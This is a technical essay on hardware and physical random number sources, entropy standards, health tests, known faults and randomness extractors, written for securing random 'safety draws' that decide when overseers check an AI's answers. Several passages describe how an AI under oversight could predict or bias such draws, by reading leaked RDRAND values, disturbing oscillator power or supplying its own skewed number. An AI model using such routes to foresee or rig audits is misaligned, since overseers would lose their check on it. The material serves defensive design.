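Many chips get randomness from small variations in timing. An inverter is a circuit whose output is the opposite of its input. If an odd number of inverters form a ring, the signal keeps switching between 0 and 1. Heat and other noise make each switch come slightly early or late. This jitter accumulates, so after a long enough wait nobody can predict whether the ring will read 0 or 1. Waiting longer makes each bit harder to predict but produces fewer bits per second. *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators* (Markettos and Moore, 2009) examines a security chip that compares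 two such rings and delivers 8 bits every 160 microseconds, or 50,000 bits a second.

Many processors have a built-in generator that programs call with a single instruction, such as Intel's RDRAND. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, describes the version in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Two inverters feed each other and hover between two states until noise tips them one way. A health test monitors the resulting bits, another circuit condenses them into seeds, and a deterministic generator built on the AES cipher turns each seed into 128-bit numbers. Under heavy load, one seed may produce up to 512 of these numbers. Intel left out the usual test connections because they could weaken security, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to inspect the noise directly. Software can still check the finished numbers for obvious faults, and some processors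 have returned faulty values.

A simple quantum optical device sends single photons (particles of light) towards a half-silvered mirror and records which of two detectors each one reaches. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing that exists beforehand determines which detector that will be, so unlimited computing power would not help an AI predict it. But real detectors differ in sensitivity, and their electronics add noise. A box that replayed a stored list of random bits would also look the same from outside, so buyers have to trust the manufacturer unless they use a much more elaborate device that runs a Bell test, an experiment whose results can certify the randomness.

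| Source | Time for 256 bits | Who might see the bits | What might disturb them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 15 minutes | Anyone in the room or watching a camera | The person who tosses or records |
| Die | A few minutes | Anyone in the room or watching a camera | The person who rolls or records |
| Ring oscillators | A few milliseconds | Software that can read the chip's output | Power supply, radio interference, neighbouring circuits |
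| Processor instruction | Microseconds | On some flawed chips, programs on other cores | Changes during manufacture |
| Quantum optical device | Usually under a millisecond | The computer that reads the device | Faulty detectors or electronics, a dishonest maker |

### Disturbance from outside

Oscillators are easy to disturb because they tend to synchronize with an outside periodic signal. The generator relies on its rings drifting apart at random. If an outside signal drives them all, they share the same jitter, and the difference the generator measures is no longer random.

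Markettos and Moore added an electrical signal to the power supply of a security chip of a kind used in cash machines, which made its random numbers easier to predict. They estimated that the number of possible 64-bit keys fell from 2^64 to about 3,300, and possible 32-bit values from about 4 billion to 225. The chip stayed within its specified voltage and reported no fault. They also interfered with a bank card issued in 2004. Its random numbers normally passed 187 of 188 statistical tests but passed only 28 under interference, while the card kept processing payments.

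The slides *EM Attacks on TRNG* point out that the 2009 attack targeted a generator with only two rings, and that the attackers had to modify a circuit board. An AI would therefore have needed a person's help. Later researchers disturbed oscillators with electromagnetic radiation, without touching the chip. Markettos and Moore suggest filtering and regulating the power supply, shielding the chip and making the rings more symmetrical, so that outside signals affect them less. They doubt that a generator could detect such an attack without becoming too sensitive to ordinary interference, which regulations require devices to tolerate.

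On some chips, an attacker can disturb a random number generator without physical access. In *Attacking Hardware Random Number Generators in a Multi-Tenant Scenario*, Koyen, Peetermans and colleagues studied a programmable chip on which several users can each configure their own circuits. These circuits are not directly connected, but they share a power supply. When a large group of circuits ran beside an oscillator generator, the voltage sagged and neighbouring random bits became more alike. When the attacking circuits filled about 18% of the chip, the estimated min-entropy fell from 7.1 bits per byte to 5.48, which means the best single guess at a byte was right about one time in 45 instead of one in 137.

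The generator's design mattered. Koyen and colleagues tested another type of generator and found no measurable loss of quality in a well-placed one, but a poorly placed one began to fail statistical tests. They also built a copy of the oscillator generator next to the original and found no sign that watching the copy helped predict the original.

They propose keeping users' circuits physically apart, giving each user a separate power supply within the chip, and adding sensors to detect unusual voltages. They advise against simply banning oscillators from users' designs, because attackers can get around the ban and honest users need oscillators for their own random number generators. When they wrote, cloud services did not let several customers share one of these chips. An AI could place circuits next to a generator in this way if it had permission to configure a programmable chip, but not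 if it could run only ordinary software.

### Leaks

A source can also produce perfect random numbers and then expose them. In June 2020, Intel and VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, disclosed such a flaw in many Intel processors. A processor's cores run programs independently but share one random number generator, and each number passes through a shared buffer on its way to the core that requested it. A new request overwrote only the part of the buffer it needed, so earlier values could remain in the rest (Intel, 2022). A program on another core could infer those values by exploiting a related flaw.

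*CROSSTALK* points out that, until then, it had seemed possible to prevent leaks of this general type by running programs that did not trust each other on separate cores. VUSec's *CROSSTalk* page reports that the team recovered an entire private key from a protected area of the processor after the program there made a single digital signature. The team expected attacks on ordinary programs to be harder but possible. The flaw affected Intel's Xeon E3 line and some processors for personal computers, but not Intel's other server processors.

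The leak did not change the numbers, so no statistical test of the generator's output could have revealed it. If a safety draw had used these numbers, an AI running on another core could not have rigged the draw, but it could have predicted the result, provided it could read the number before it had to commit to an answer.

VUSec first reported a leak from the buffer in September 2018 and showed in July 2019 that it exposed random numbers to other cores. Intel did not release a fix until June 2020, when it updated the processors' internal code to clear old values before another core can reach them. Clearing them blocks the whole memory bus and slows the machine, so Intel applied the fix only to the two random number instructions and one that produces keys. Anyone using an affected processor for a safety draw needs the update, and still has to assume that no similar leak remains undiscovered.

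### Changes during manufacture

A factory could also weaken a generator while making it. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that this could be done by changing only the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to make transistors work. Altering them in a few transistors can make part of a circuit output a constant value. The team applied such changes to a generator layout derived from Intel's design, not to an actual Intel chip. The altered generator still produced 128-bit numbers, but in the version they tested, only 32 of the bits that determined each number were unknown to whoever had made the change. That left about 4 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

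The output looked random to everyone else because the AES cipher hides a shortage of randomness well. It passed a standard set of statistical tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the generator's built-in self-test, which compares only a short checksum with its expected value. The altered circuit had the same wires and the same number of transistors as the original, so comparing their visible layers would have shown no difference. Becker and colleagues knew of no reported case of a maliciously altered chip in use.

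Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a partial remedy from 2023. Researchers used software to compare thousands of electron microscope images of four chips with the design files. The software found 37 of 40 deliberate discrepancies, and the three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest components. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that the method would detect a change in impurities alone. The inspection also requires the original design files and elaborate chemical and mechanical preparation of the chip, so a buyer could examine a sample but not the chip that makes the draws.

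### Asking a language model for a random number

Language models give heavily skewed answers when asked to pick a random number, although asking one is easier than installing a generator. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that the answers were often nearly deterministic, and that the most common numbers depended on the model and the language of the prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with 200 requests for each task. The model chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time, a min-entropy of only 0.23 bits per flip. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of cases.

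Newer models can be just as skewed. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 choices between equivalent options, 50 times each, and told them to choose at random without writing out reasoning. They scored the results from 0, for always choosing the same option, to 1, for choosing all options equally often. On the English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and the best model, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.78. *FLIPS* (2026) identifies models by such irregularities, which could therefore also help an AI predict another model's choices.

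When a model is asked for a random number, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate program called the sampler then picks a token using an ordinary random number generator. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) separated the model's effect from the sampler's by calculating the model's probabilities for every number directly instead of counting its answers. The study covered 18 families of open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

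The skew came mainly from the models. A common sampler setting, which discards the least likely tokens, typically added only 0.035 to the statistical distance from uniform. Training models to follow instructions increased the skew in all 15 families for which Ansari could compare versions with and without that training. When one small Google model chose a number from 1 to 30, the training raised the distance from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible. With the start of the answer already filled in, the trained model assigned almost all the probability to 17. Jang and colleagues found that the skew increased at every training stage in another model family.

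The models trained to follow instructions also rarely chose the ends of the range, giving 1 and the highest number at most about a thousandth of the average probability of the numbers in between. If software asked such a model for a number from 1 to 100 and ordered a check whenever it answered 100, the check would happen at most about once in 100,000 answers instead of once in 100.

A better generator in the sampler would not help, because if the model puts all its probability on 17, any generator will draw 17. Even if the model's probabilities were uniform, its output would be no harder to predict than the sampler's generator. Written reasoning does not supply the missing randomness either. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) quotes a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that describes calling its "internal pseudo-random number generator", although a language model has no such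 component. Jang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to work through a sampling procedure step by step reduced its average distance from the requested distribution only from 0.52 to 0.48.

One model was much better at describing a distribution than at drawing from it. When told that A should have a probability of 70% and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 separate draws, but it stated both probabilities correctly when asked for them. A developer can therefore have a model state the probabilities and use ordinary software with a proper random number generator to make the draw.

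If the AI under oversight picks the number for a safety draw, its own policy sets the odds, so the event is riggable by definition. Letting the AI call a real random number generator as a tool solves this only if other software reads the result directly. Otherwise the AI could request another number or report a different one.

### Separating and combining sources

Overseers can move the generator away from the AI, combine several sources, or both. The oscillator experiments are a reason to give the generator its own power supply and keep it away from other users' circuits, and the Intel flaw is a reason to put it on a separate machine instead of a separate core. Separation works only if nobody has overlooked another connection. Overseers also have to protect the route the numbers take to the software that uses them.

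Combining sources lets the overseers rely on any one of them without knowing which is sound. The usual way to combine two bits is the exclusive-or (XOR) operation, which gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose that two independent bits are 0 with probabilities ½ + a and ½ + b. Then the probability that the combined bit is 0 is

(½ + a)(½ + b) + (½ − a)(½ − b) = ½ + 2ab.

If a coin has a bias of a = 0.008 and an electronic generator has a bias of b = 0.1, the combined bit is 0 with a probability of 50.16%, so it is fairer than either. If the AI has learned the generator's bit, b is ½ or −½ from its point of view, and the combined bit is only as fair as the coin. The AI's best guess of the combined bit is then right 50.8% of the time.

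The calculation fails if the sources depend on each other. If two oscillators lock together and always produce the same bit, the combined bit is always 0. Adding more rings to a chip can therefore give a false sense of safety. Some designs use tens or hundreds of identical rings to raise the chance that one is switching at an unpredictable moment, but Markettos and Moore warn that identical rings may be particularly vulnerable because they respond to the same frequencies. Coin tosses and a processor's generator have much less in common, so it would be hard to disturb both in the same way.

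The order of the contributions also matters, because a source that can react to the other's bit can set its own to produce any result. A processor that both supplies random numbers and combines them with coin tosses could in principle do this, because it receives the tosses before it computes the result. If a separate computer combines the inputs after both are fixed, neither the chip's maker nor the person tossing the coin can determine the seed alone. The overseers then have to trust that computer and keep the AI from reading its memory.

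## Measuring how unpredictable a source is

Turning raw bits into a seed requires knowing how unpredictable they are, which evaluators express as min-entropy per sample. If each sample contains half a bit of min-entropy, a seed with 256 bits of min-entropy needs at least 512 samples. If the evaluator has overestimated the source's min-entropy by a factor of two, those 512 samples supply only 128 bits.

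The evaluator has to examine the raw samples, before any processing. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signing device, explains that processed output reveals very little about the noise behind it, because processing makes even a weak source look uniform. It also notes that people often confuse NIST SP 800-22, a set of tests for patterns in a generator's output, with SP 800-90B, which deals with the raw samples.

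### The American and German methods

Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues set out the American method in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (2018), better known as SP 800-90B. The 2018 edition is still current, and NIST (2025) lists only two small numerical errors in it. The maker of a source supplies at least a million raw samples, its own entropy estimate and a technical argument for that estimate. A laboratory then tests whether the samples are independent and all follow the same odds. If the maker claims they are and do, and the tests find no evidence against it, the laboratory counts how often the most common value appears and adds a margin for sampling error. For a million fair bits, that value appears about 50% of the time and the margin raises the figure to 50.13%, which gives an estimate of 0.996 bits of min-entropy per bit.

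Few real sources qualify for this simple treatment. For the others, the laboratory runs ten estimators. Some search for repeated patterns, and four try to predict each sample from earlier ones. The laboratory then uses the lowest of the ten results, or the maker's own estimate if that is lower.

The laboratory also restarts the source 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart. This is meant to detect a device that replays the same sequence every time, which might look perfect in one long recording even though anyone who had seen one run could predict the next. The laboratory estimates the entropy of these samples twice, first in the order they were recorded, then regrouped so that the first samples from every restart come together, followed by all the second samples, and so on. The source fails if either estimate is less than half of the original figure. Otherwise, the lowest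 of the three becomes the official figure for the raw samples.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the current version of its standard, AIS 20/31, in September 2024. A maker who wants to certify a physical source must first provide a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the physical noise produces the bits. For a ring oscillator, the maker might use the amount of jitter in each cycle to calculate the probability that the ring reads 1 after a given wait. The maker must justify the model from the design and the scientific literature, and use it to derive a lower limit on the entropy. Statistical tests then check whether real samples fit the model.

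PTG.2 is a class of physical sources suitable for seeding other generators. Their output must have at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per bit, or 0.9998 bits of Shannon entropy. At 0.98 bits of min-entropy, the best guess at a single bit is right 50.7% of the time, about as often as a guess at a coin toss by someone who can see which side starts up. Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing* explains that makers of generators in the strictest class, PTG.3, can now claim min-entropy as high as 1 − 2^−32 per bit.

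Staff of both agencies compared the two standards in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) and agree that a trustworthy estimate requires knowledge of the physical process, and that statistical methods that treat the source as a black box are only a sanity check. But the American standard makes a stochastic model optional. If the maker's argument is weak and its own estimate is too high, the ten estimators determine the result. In the German scheme, black-box tests can refute an entropy claim but never establish one.

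### How accurate the estimators are

Researchers can test the estimators on simulated sources whose entropy they can calculate. *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* (Hill and Jackson, 2019) found that the estimators tracked the true entropy well for simple sources, such as a biased coin or one whose tosses tend to repeat.

The estimators underrate nearly ideal sources. In a million trials on bits that should have been close to perfect, the ten estimators gave a median result of about 0.85 bits of entropy per bit. The main cause is one estimator, which is based on how well the data can be compressed. *On the Efficient Estimation of Min-Entropy* (2020) reports that this estimator's results are often too low. The same estimator determined the result for all six configurations of a cheap diode-based source in *Gain-Dependent Entropy Characterization of a Zener Avalanche Noise TRNG* (2026).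 Underrating a source doesn't reduce security, but the designer has to spend more time collecting samples, in this case 302 bits for a 256-bit seed instead of 256.

Another of the ten estimators can overestimate entropy, which is the dangerous kind of error. It looks for long repeated strings, and *Generalized LRS Estimator for Min-entropy Estimation* (2021) shows that it effectively measures how often two samples agree rather than how often the best guess is right. Suppose a source produces one value half the time and otherwise picks from an enormous number of values. Two samples agree about a quarter of the time, which suggests two bits of entropy, but the best guess is right half the time, so the min-entropy is one bit. Using the lowest of the ten estimates, as the rule requires, protects against this error if another estimator gives the right answer.

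Published studies disagree about whether the official estimators give too much or too little entropy for ring oscillators. *On Entropy and Bit Patterns of Ring Oscillator Jitter* (2021) compared the estimators with a mathematical model on 16,000 simulated sequences of 8 million bits each, and the estimators gave lower values than the model. Hill and Jackson found that the estimates were often above the lower end of the range allowed by their own model, so the estimates could be too high.

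The error becomes much larger if part of the jitter is predictable. Some jitter comes from the power supply and from other circuits switching on and off, and someone who understood the chip well enough could predict it. Hill and Jackson considered a case in which only 30% of the jitter, measured by its standard deviation, is unpredictable. An oscillator for which the estimators gave 0.7 bits of min-entropy per output bit would then have only between 0.08 and 0.15. A designer who trusted the estimate would collect 366 output bits for a 256-bit seed. In the worst case, those bits would contain about 31 bits of min-entropy, so a single guess at the whole string would have about a one in two billion chance of being right.

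Predictable and unpredictable jitter look the same in the output data, so no statistical test of the output could tell them apart. Adding a small, regular and completely predictable signal to a noise source even raised its estimated entropy. If a source's rating improves after installation, an overseer should therefore check for interference before trusting the new rating.

The sample may also be too short. A source may behave differently after a pattern that almost never occurs, and an evaluator can't measure that behaviour without seeing the pattern many times. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) proves lower bounds on how much data any method needs. Its argument uses a source that is fair except after a certain number of zeros in a row. Suppose that after 20 zeros, the next bit is 0 with a probability of 50.7%. A run of 20 zeros appears about once in a million bits, and distinguishing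 50.7% from 50% with 99% confidence takes roughly 100,000 such runs. The evaluator would need over 100 billion bits, about 100,000 times the minimum that SP 800-90B requires.

### Why a high score proves little against an adversary

The nearly perfect bits in Hill and Jackson's trials came from Intel's RDRAND instruction, whose final stage is a deterministic generator. For an AI that knew the generator's seeds, these bits would have had no min-entropy. The estimators would still have given the same score, because they measure how well ten particular methods predict the data, and none of those methods uses the seeds.

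A poor generator can score well on the NIST estimators. *Statistical testing of random number generators and their improvement using randomness extraction* (2024) applied them to three generators. A commercial quantum device received the highest score, 0.895 bits of min-entropy per output bit. A shift register, a simple circuit whose 32-bit starting state determines all its later output, scored similarly. Its output cannot contain more than 32 bits of min-entropy, however long it is.

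Hill and Jackson have a related objection to designs that use XOR to combine many ring oscillators. With enough rings, the combined output looks excellent even if no ring has any jitter. SP 800-90B allows a maker to treat such a group as a single noise source, in which case the laboratory never sees the individual rings. An overseer could ask for separate samples from each ring.

Sönmez Turan and colleagues assume that the developer understands the source and has made a good-faith effort, so their method is not designed to expose a dishonest developer. They allow the developer to record the test samples itself and sign a statement about how it did so. For a safety draw, it would be better to have someone independent record the samples on a machine the AI cannot reach. Even then, a good result would only rule out certain faults. A physical model is stronger evidence because it explains why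 nobody could predict the bits, but only if the device in use was built as the model describes.

### Health tests while the source runs

A source can be sound when a laboratory examines it and fail later because of heat, age or interference. Both standards therefore require the source to test its own noise when it starts and while it runs. The German standard lets the maker choose the tests, but the maker must show that they detect the failures that the physical model predicts. The American standard provides two tests, which makers may replace with others that detect the same failures at least as well.

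The repetition count test detects a source that is stuck on one value. If independent samples each have at least H bits of min-entropy, the probability that a sample is followed by n − 1 identical ones is at most 2^(−H(n − 1)). The maker chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate a, and the test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row, where

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(a) / H⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With a = 2^−20 and one bit of entropy per sample, C = 1 + 20 = 21. With half a bit per sample, C = 1 + 40 = 41, because a less random source produces long runs more often.

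A rate of 2^−20 is roughly one false alarm per million samples, so a source that delivers a million bits a second would trigger one about every second. Makers may choose a rate as low as 2^−40, or even lower. At 2^−40, false alarms would be about two weeks apart, but a source with one bit per sample would have to produce the same value 41 times in a row before the test raised an alarm.

The adaptive proportion test detects a value that has become too common, even if it doesn't repeat consecutively. It takes one sample as a reference and counts how often that value appears in a window of 1,024 samples, including the reference. (The window is 512 if samples can take more than two values.) The cutoff is the count that a source with the claimed entropy would reach with probability at most a. Bits from a fair source should match the reference about 512 times, and the test raises an alarm at 589.

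| Claimed min-entropy per bit | Identical bits in a row that raise an alarm | Expected count of the commoner value in 1,024 bits | Count that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 512 | 589 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 588 | 664 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 676 | 748 |
| 0.4 | 51 | 776 | 840 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 891 | 941 |

These are the official cutoffs for a = 2^−20. Hill and Jackson calculate that 589 and 840 should each be one higher, because the reference always matches itself.

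Both tests are weak because they can take a long time to detect a partial failure. If a supposedly fair source drifted until 55% of its bits were 1, the adaptive proportion test would take about 30,000 bits on average to detect the change, and at 52% it would take several million. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give a similar example for the repetition count test. A source rated at eight bits of entropy per sample, with a cutoff of six, could drop to four bits and still produce about a million samples before the alarm. The source may release its output while the tests run, so overseers might already have used those samples for safety draws.

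Both tests miss some total failures. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 forever never gives the same value twice in a row and matches the reference exactly 512 times, though anyone could predict it. SP 800-90B requires makers to add their own tests for any such failures they know of or suspect.

The cutoffs can also be too lax. Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, found that the standard formulas give both tests little power to detect faults in most designs, and noted that makers are free to choose stricter values. Hill and Jackson pointed out that the standard sets no upper limit, so a maker could claim to have a test that reports a fault only after more than 1,024 matches in a window of 1,024, which can never happen. Anyone buying a source for safety draws should ask for its cutoffs as well as its certificate.

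### The AMD faults

*rdrand instruction fails after resume on AMD family 22 CPU* (Leung, October 2014) reported that after a computer with a then-recent AMD processor woke from sleep, it could not generate encryption keys and remote logins failed. The processor's RDRAND instruction was returning a number made entirely of ones every time, with a flag that signalled success. According to LinuxReviews' *RDRAND stops returning random values on older AMD CPUs after suspend* (2019), the encryption library OpenSSL worked around this by not using RDRAND, but the underlying fault remained.

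The RDRAND fault came to wider attention in 2019 because systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux computers, had begun using RDRAND to generate identifiers. TechPowerUp reported that affected machines could not go to sleep a second time. The systemd developers released a patch, but LinuxReviews' *AMD finally submits kernel patch for broken RDRAND on older AMD APUs* notes that it fixed only the visible symptoms. In August 2019, Lendacky (2019) of AMD attributed the fault to start-up firmware (BIOS) that omitted necessary steps when the computer woke. Lendacky's patch, *[PATCH] x86/CPU/AMD*, made Linux hide RDRAND from other programs on the affected processor families.

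A second fault surfaced the same year. Some Ryzen 3000 processors always returned 32 ones, whether or not they had been suspended, and also reported success. Kjellström (2020), in *Some AMD cpus with RDRAND fail to produce random numbers after suspend/resume*, warned readers not to confuse the two faults. AMD corrected the Ryzen fault in July 2019, but Weimer (2019), in *0xFFFFFFFF is the loneliest number that you'll ever do*, quotes a complaint that circuit board manufacturers were slow to pass the correction on. In the meantime, some versions of Linux would not start.

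In both cases, people noticed the fault because ordinary software stopped working. A repetition count test on the finished numbers would have caught either fault, because the cutoff for a number that should have 32 or 64 bits of entropy is 2, so the test fails when the same number appears twice in a row. A program that checked only the success flag would have missed both. A certification laboratory might also have missed the sleep fault, because the American standard lets the maker define what counts as a restart, and switching the power off and on is not the same as waking from sleep.

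A safety draw could have failed without any crash. Suppose software divides the random number by 100 and orders a check if the remainder is 0. The remainder is always 95 for a number made of 32 ones in binary and always 15 for one made of 64 ones, so the software would never order a check. The AI would not have needed to interfere. If the overseers handled few answers, they might have attributed the first few days without a check to luck, because the scheme checks only one answer in a hundred.

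The most recent fault affected RDSEED, an instruction that supplies seeds for other generators, on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD disclosed in October 2025 that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms could return 0 far too often while signalling success, though the 64-bit form was not affected. A Meta engineer had found the fault and could reproduce it reliably by putting the computer's memory under heavy load, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-44990 · Amd · Ryzen 9000 +5* (2025). The first report appeared on the public Linux kernel mailing list, so AMD could not prepare a correction in private. It released corrections for the various models between late October and late December.

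This fault was harder to detect than a constant output, because the false zeros appeared among good numbers. If one 32-bit number in a hundred were a false zero, independently of the others, a repetition count test on the numbers would encounter two zeros in a row only about once in 10,000 numbers. A test on an idle computer could have missed the fault. AMD describes it as a possible misclassification of failure as success, which suggests that the noise itself may not have been faulty. In that case, the health tests in the standards would also have missed the fault, since they are applied to the noise before any processing.

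AMD also warned that an attacker running programs on the same computer could influence the returned values. An AI in that position might have been able to change the odds of a safety draw as well as predict it. Extra zeros would have caused extra checks under the remainder rule, but would have prevented checks if the code checked an answer only when the number was above some threshold.

Until the correction arrived, AMD advised programmers to use the 64-bit form, hide the instruction from software, or treat every 0 as a failure and retry. Retrying is harmless when the number becomes part of a seed. But if a program orders a check only when a 16-bit number equals 0, retrying would prevent it from ever ordering one. A 0 should come up once in 65,536 draws, close to the rate at which Christiano suggested consulting a person.

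## Turning weak randomness into nearly fair bits

An extractor turns a source's raw samples into nearly uniform bits, but it always depends on some assumption about the source. Assumptions that are reasonable for undisturbed noise can fail once an AI can influence the source.

### A biased coin

John von Neumann described the simplest extractor in 1951. The user tosses a coin twice. If the results differ, the user outputs the first one; if they are the same, the user ignores both and starts again. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, heads followed by tails has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and tails followed by heads has the same probability. A pair therefore yields a bit with probability 0.42, and the bit is exactly fair. The user does not need to know how biased the coin is. With this coin, a 256-bit seed takes about 1,220 tosses on average.

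Barak, Shaltiel and Tromer (2003) report in *True Random Number Generators Secure in a Changing Environment* that Intel used this method in an early hardware generator. They warn that it may fail if the bits have different biases or depend on each other. For example, if the chance of heads is 70% on the first toss of each pair but 60% on the second, heads-tails has a probability of 28% and tails-heads 18%, so the output is heads 61% of the time.

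Dependence between tosses is just as much of a problem. In the coin-tossing experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, someone who saw the toss before a pair could guess that pair's output with 50.8% accuracy, the same as for a single toss, so von Neumann's method would not help against that observer.

### An adversary who adjusts the odds

In the 1980s, Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied random sources in which an adversary sees all the earlier bits and then sets the probability that the next bit is 1, within fixed limits such as 30% and 70%. *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2014) describes the adversary as choosing between two biased coins before each toss. An AI that could read a generator's raw bits while slightly disturbing its power supply would be an adversary of this kind.

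Von Neumann's method makes such a source worse. Suppose the adversary wants the output to be heads. It gives the first toss a 70% chance of heads. If heads comes up, it makes tails 70% likely on the second toss, so heads-tails has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If tails comes up first, it makes tails 70% likely again, so the pair will probably not count, and tails-heads has a probability of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The output is heads with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%.

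Combining many bits with XOR does not work either. If ten bits are independent and each has a 70% chance of being 1, their XOR is within 0.01 percentage points of fair. But once the first nine bits are set, the last bit decides the result, so a Santha-Vazirani adversary can bias that bit and get the outcome it wants 70% of the time.

Santha and Vazirani proved that no fixed function does better. Windows on Theory's *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* (2012) introduces several proofs of the theorem, and a short argument runs as follows. For any function that turns n bits into one, at least half of the 2^n possible strings give the same output, say 1. From these, the adversary picks exactly half of all strings, then spreads 70% of the probability evenly over them and 30% evenly over the rest. The output is then 1 at least 70% of the time.

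The adversary can produce this distribution without exceeding its limits. Each favoured string is 7/3 times as likely as each of the others. After any beginning, as many strings continue with a 0 as with a 1. The next bit is most biased when all the strings that continue with one value are favoured and none of the others are. Its odds are then 7 to 3, which is exactly the 70% limit.

The source in this theorem has plenty of randomness. Any guess at 1,000 of its bits is right with probability at most 0.7^1000, so those bits have at least 514 bits of min-entropy. Even so, no fixed function can turn them into a single bit that is reliably fairer than the raw ones.

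If the overseers can assume nothing about the source except its min-entropy, the adversary can control the output completely. Barak and colleagues point out that any function with a one-bit output divides the n-bit strings into those that give 0 and those that give 1. A source that is uniform over the larger group has at least n − 1 bits of min-entropy, but the function always gives the same output on it. An adversary could create such a source by drawing uniform strings until one fell in the larger group, which would take at most two draws on average.

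### Choosing the function at random

In all of these arguments, the adversary knows the function and fits the source to it. A seeded extractor prevents this by using a random seed to choose the function from a large family. A suitable family is universal, meaning that for any two different inputs, a randomly chosen member gives the same m-bit output with probability at most 2^−m. One such family uses Toeplitz matrices, which are grids of bits with a constant value along each diagonal. Each row selects some bits of the input, and their XOR is one bit of the output.

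The leftover hash lemma gives the number of bits that this method can extract. *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) attributes it to Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. Suppose that a sample has at least k bits of min-entropy and that the seed is uniform and independent of the sample. Then the output is within statistical distance e of uniform, even for someone who knows the seed, if its length m is at most

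m = k − 2 log₂(1/e).

With 256 bits of min-entropy and e = 2^−64, this is 256 − 128 = 128 bits.

The proof compares two independent samples processed with the same seed. The samples are identical with a probability of at most 2^−k. If they differ, their outputs agree with a probability of at most 2^−m, which is how often two uniform strings would agree. The outputs therefore agree at most 2^−k more often than uniform strings do. A standard inequality converts this small excess into a statistical distance of at most

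½ × 2^(−(k − m)/2),

or 2^−65 in the example. According to *On the Commitment Capacity of Unfair Noisy Channels* (2019), no extractor with a public seed can improve on this output length by more than a constant number of bits.

The k in the formula must be the min-entropy given everything the AI knows. *Leftover Hashing Against Quantum Side Information* (2010) shows that this is the right measure even if the adversary stores its information in a quantum system. If the AI has read 50 bits of the sample, k may fall from 256 to 206, which would raise the bound on the distance from 2^−65 to 2^−40. Overseers who are unsure of their entropy estimate can collect a longer sample, which usually takes only a few milliseconds more.

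An extractor cannot add randomness that the sample lacks. To test their software, Barak and colleagues used electronic books as the samples, including *Moby-Dick*, *Frankenstein* and the complete works of Shakespeare. The 30 megabytes of output passed DIEHARD, a well-known set of statistical tests, but anyone with the same books and the seed could have reproduced every bit.

This method needs a random seed, but overseers can publish the seed and reuse it because the output is nearly uniform even for someone who knows the seed. A Toeplitz matrix that turns 512 bits into 128 requires a 639-bit seed, or about 250 rolls of a die. Overseers can use that seed to process millions of samples, provided that each sample has enough min-entropy given all the earlier ones and that none of them depends on the seed.

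A single long-lived seed carries its own small risk. *On the Failure Probability of Quantum Leftover Hashing with Bad Seeds* (2026) notes that the lemma's guarantee holds on average over seeds, so individual seeds can be worse. If the average distance is 2^−65, at most one seed in about four billion can give a distance above 2^−33. Overseers could reduce the risk further by collecting more min-entropy for each sample.

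Many practical generators use a cryptographic hash function or a cipher instead of a universal family. Barak and colleagues object that nobody has proved these functions extract randomness well. Cryptographers have studied them intensively, but mostly for other properties, such as how hard it is to find two inputs with the same output.

### Two independent sources

A second source can take the place of the seed, even if neither source is close to uniform. Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich began the study of such extractors in the 1980s. In their simplest construction, each source supplies n bits. The extractor marks the positions where both samples have a 1 and outputs 0 if the number of marks is even and 1 if it is odd. For independent samples with k₁ and k₂ bits of min-entropy, the output is within

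½ × 2^((n − k₁ − k₂)/2)

of a fair bit. If two 512-bit samples have 320 bits of min-entropy each, the distance is at most 2^−65.

The two samples together must have more than n bits of min-entropy, so if they have equal amounts, each needs more than n/2 bits, or half its length. The method can fail when each has exactly n/2 bits. Suppose the first sample is uniform in its left half and zero elsewhere, and the second is uniform in its right half and zero elsewhere. They never have a 1 in the same position, so the output is always 0.

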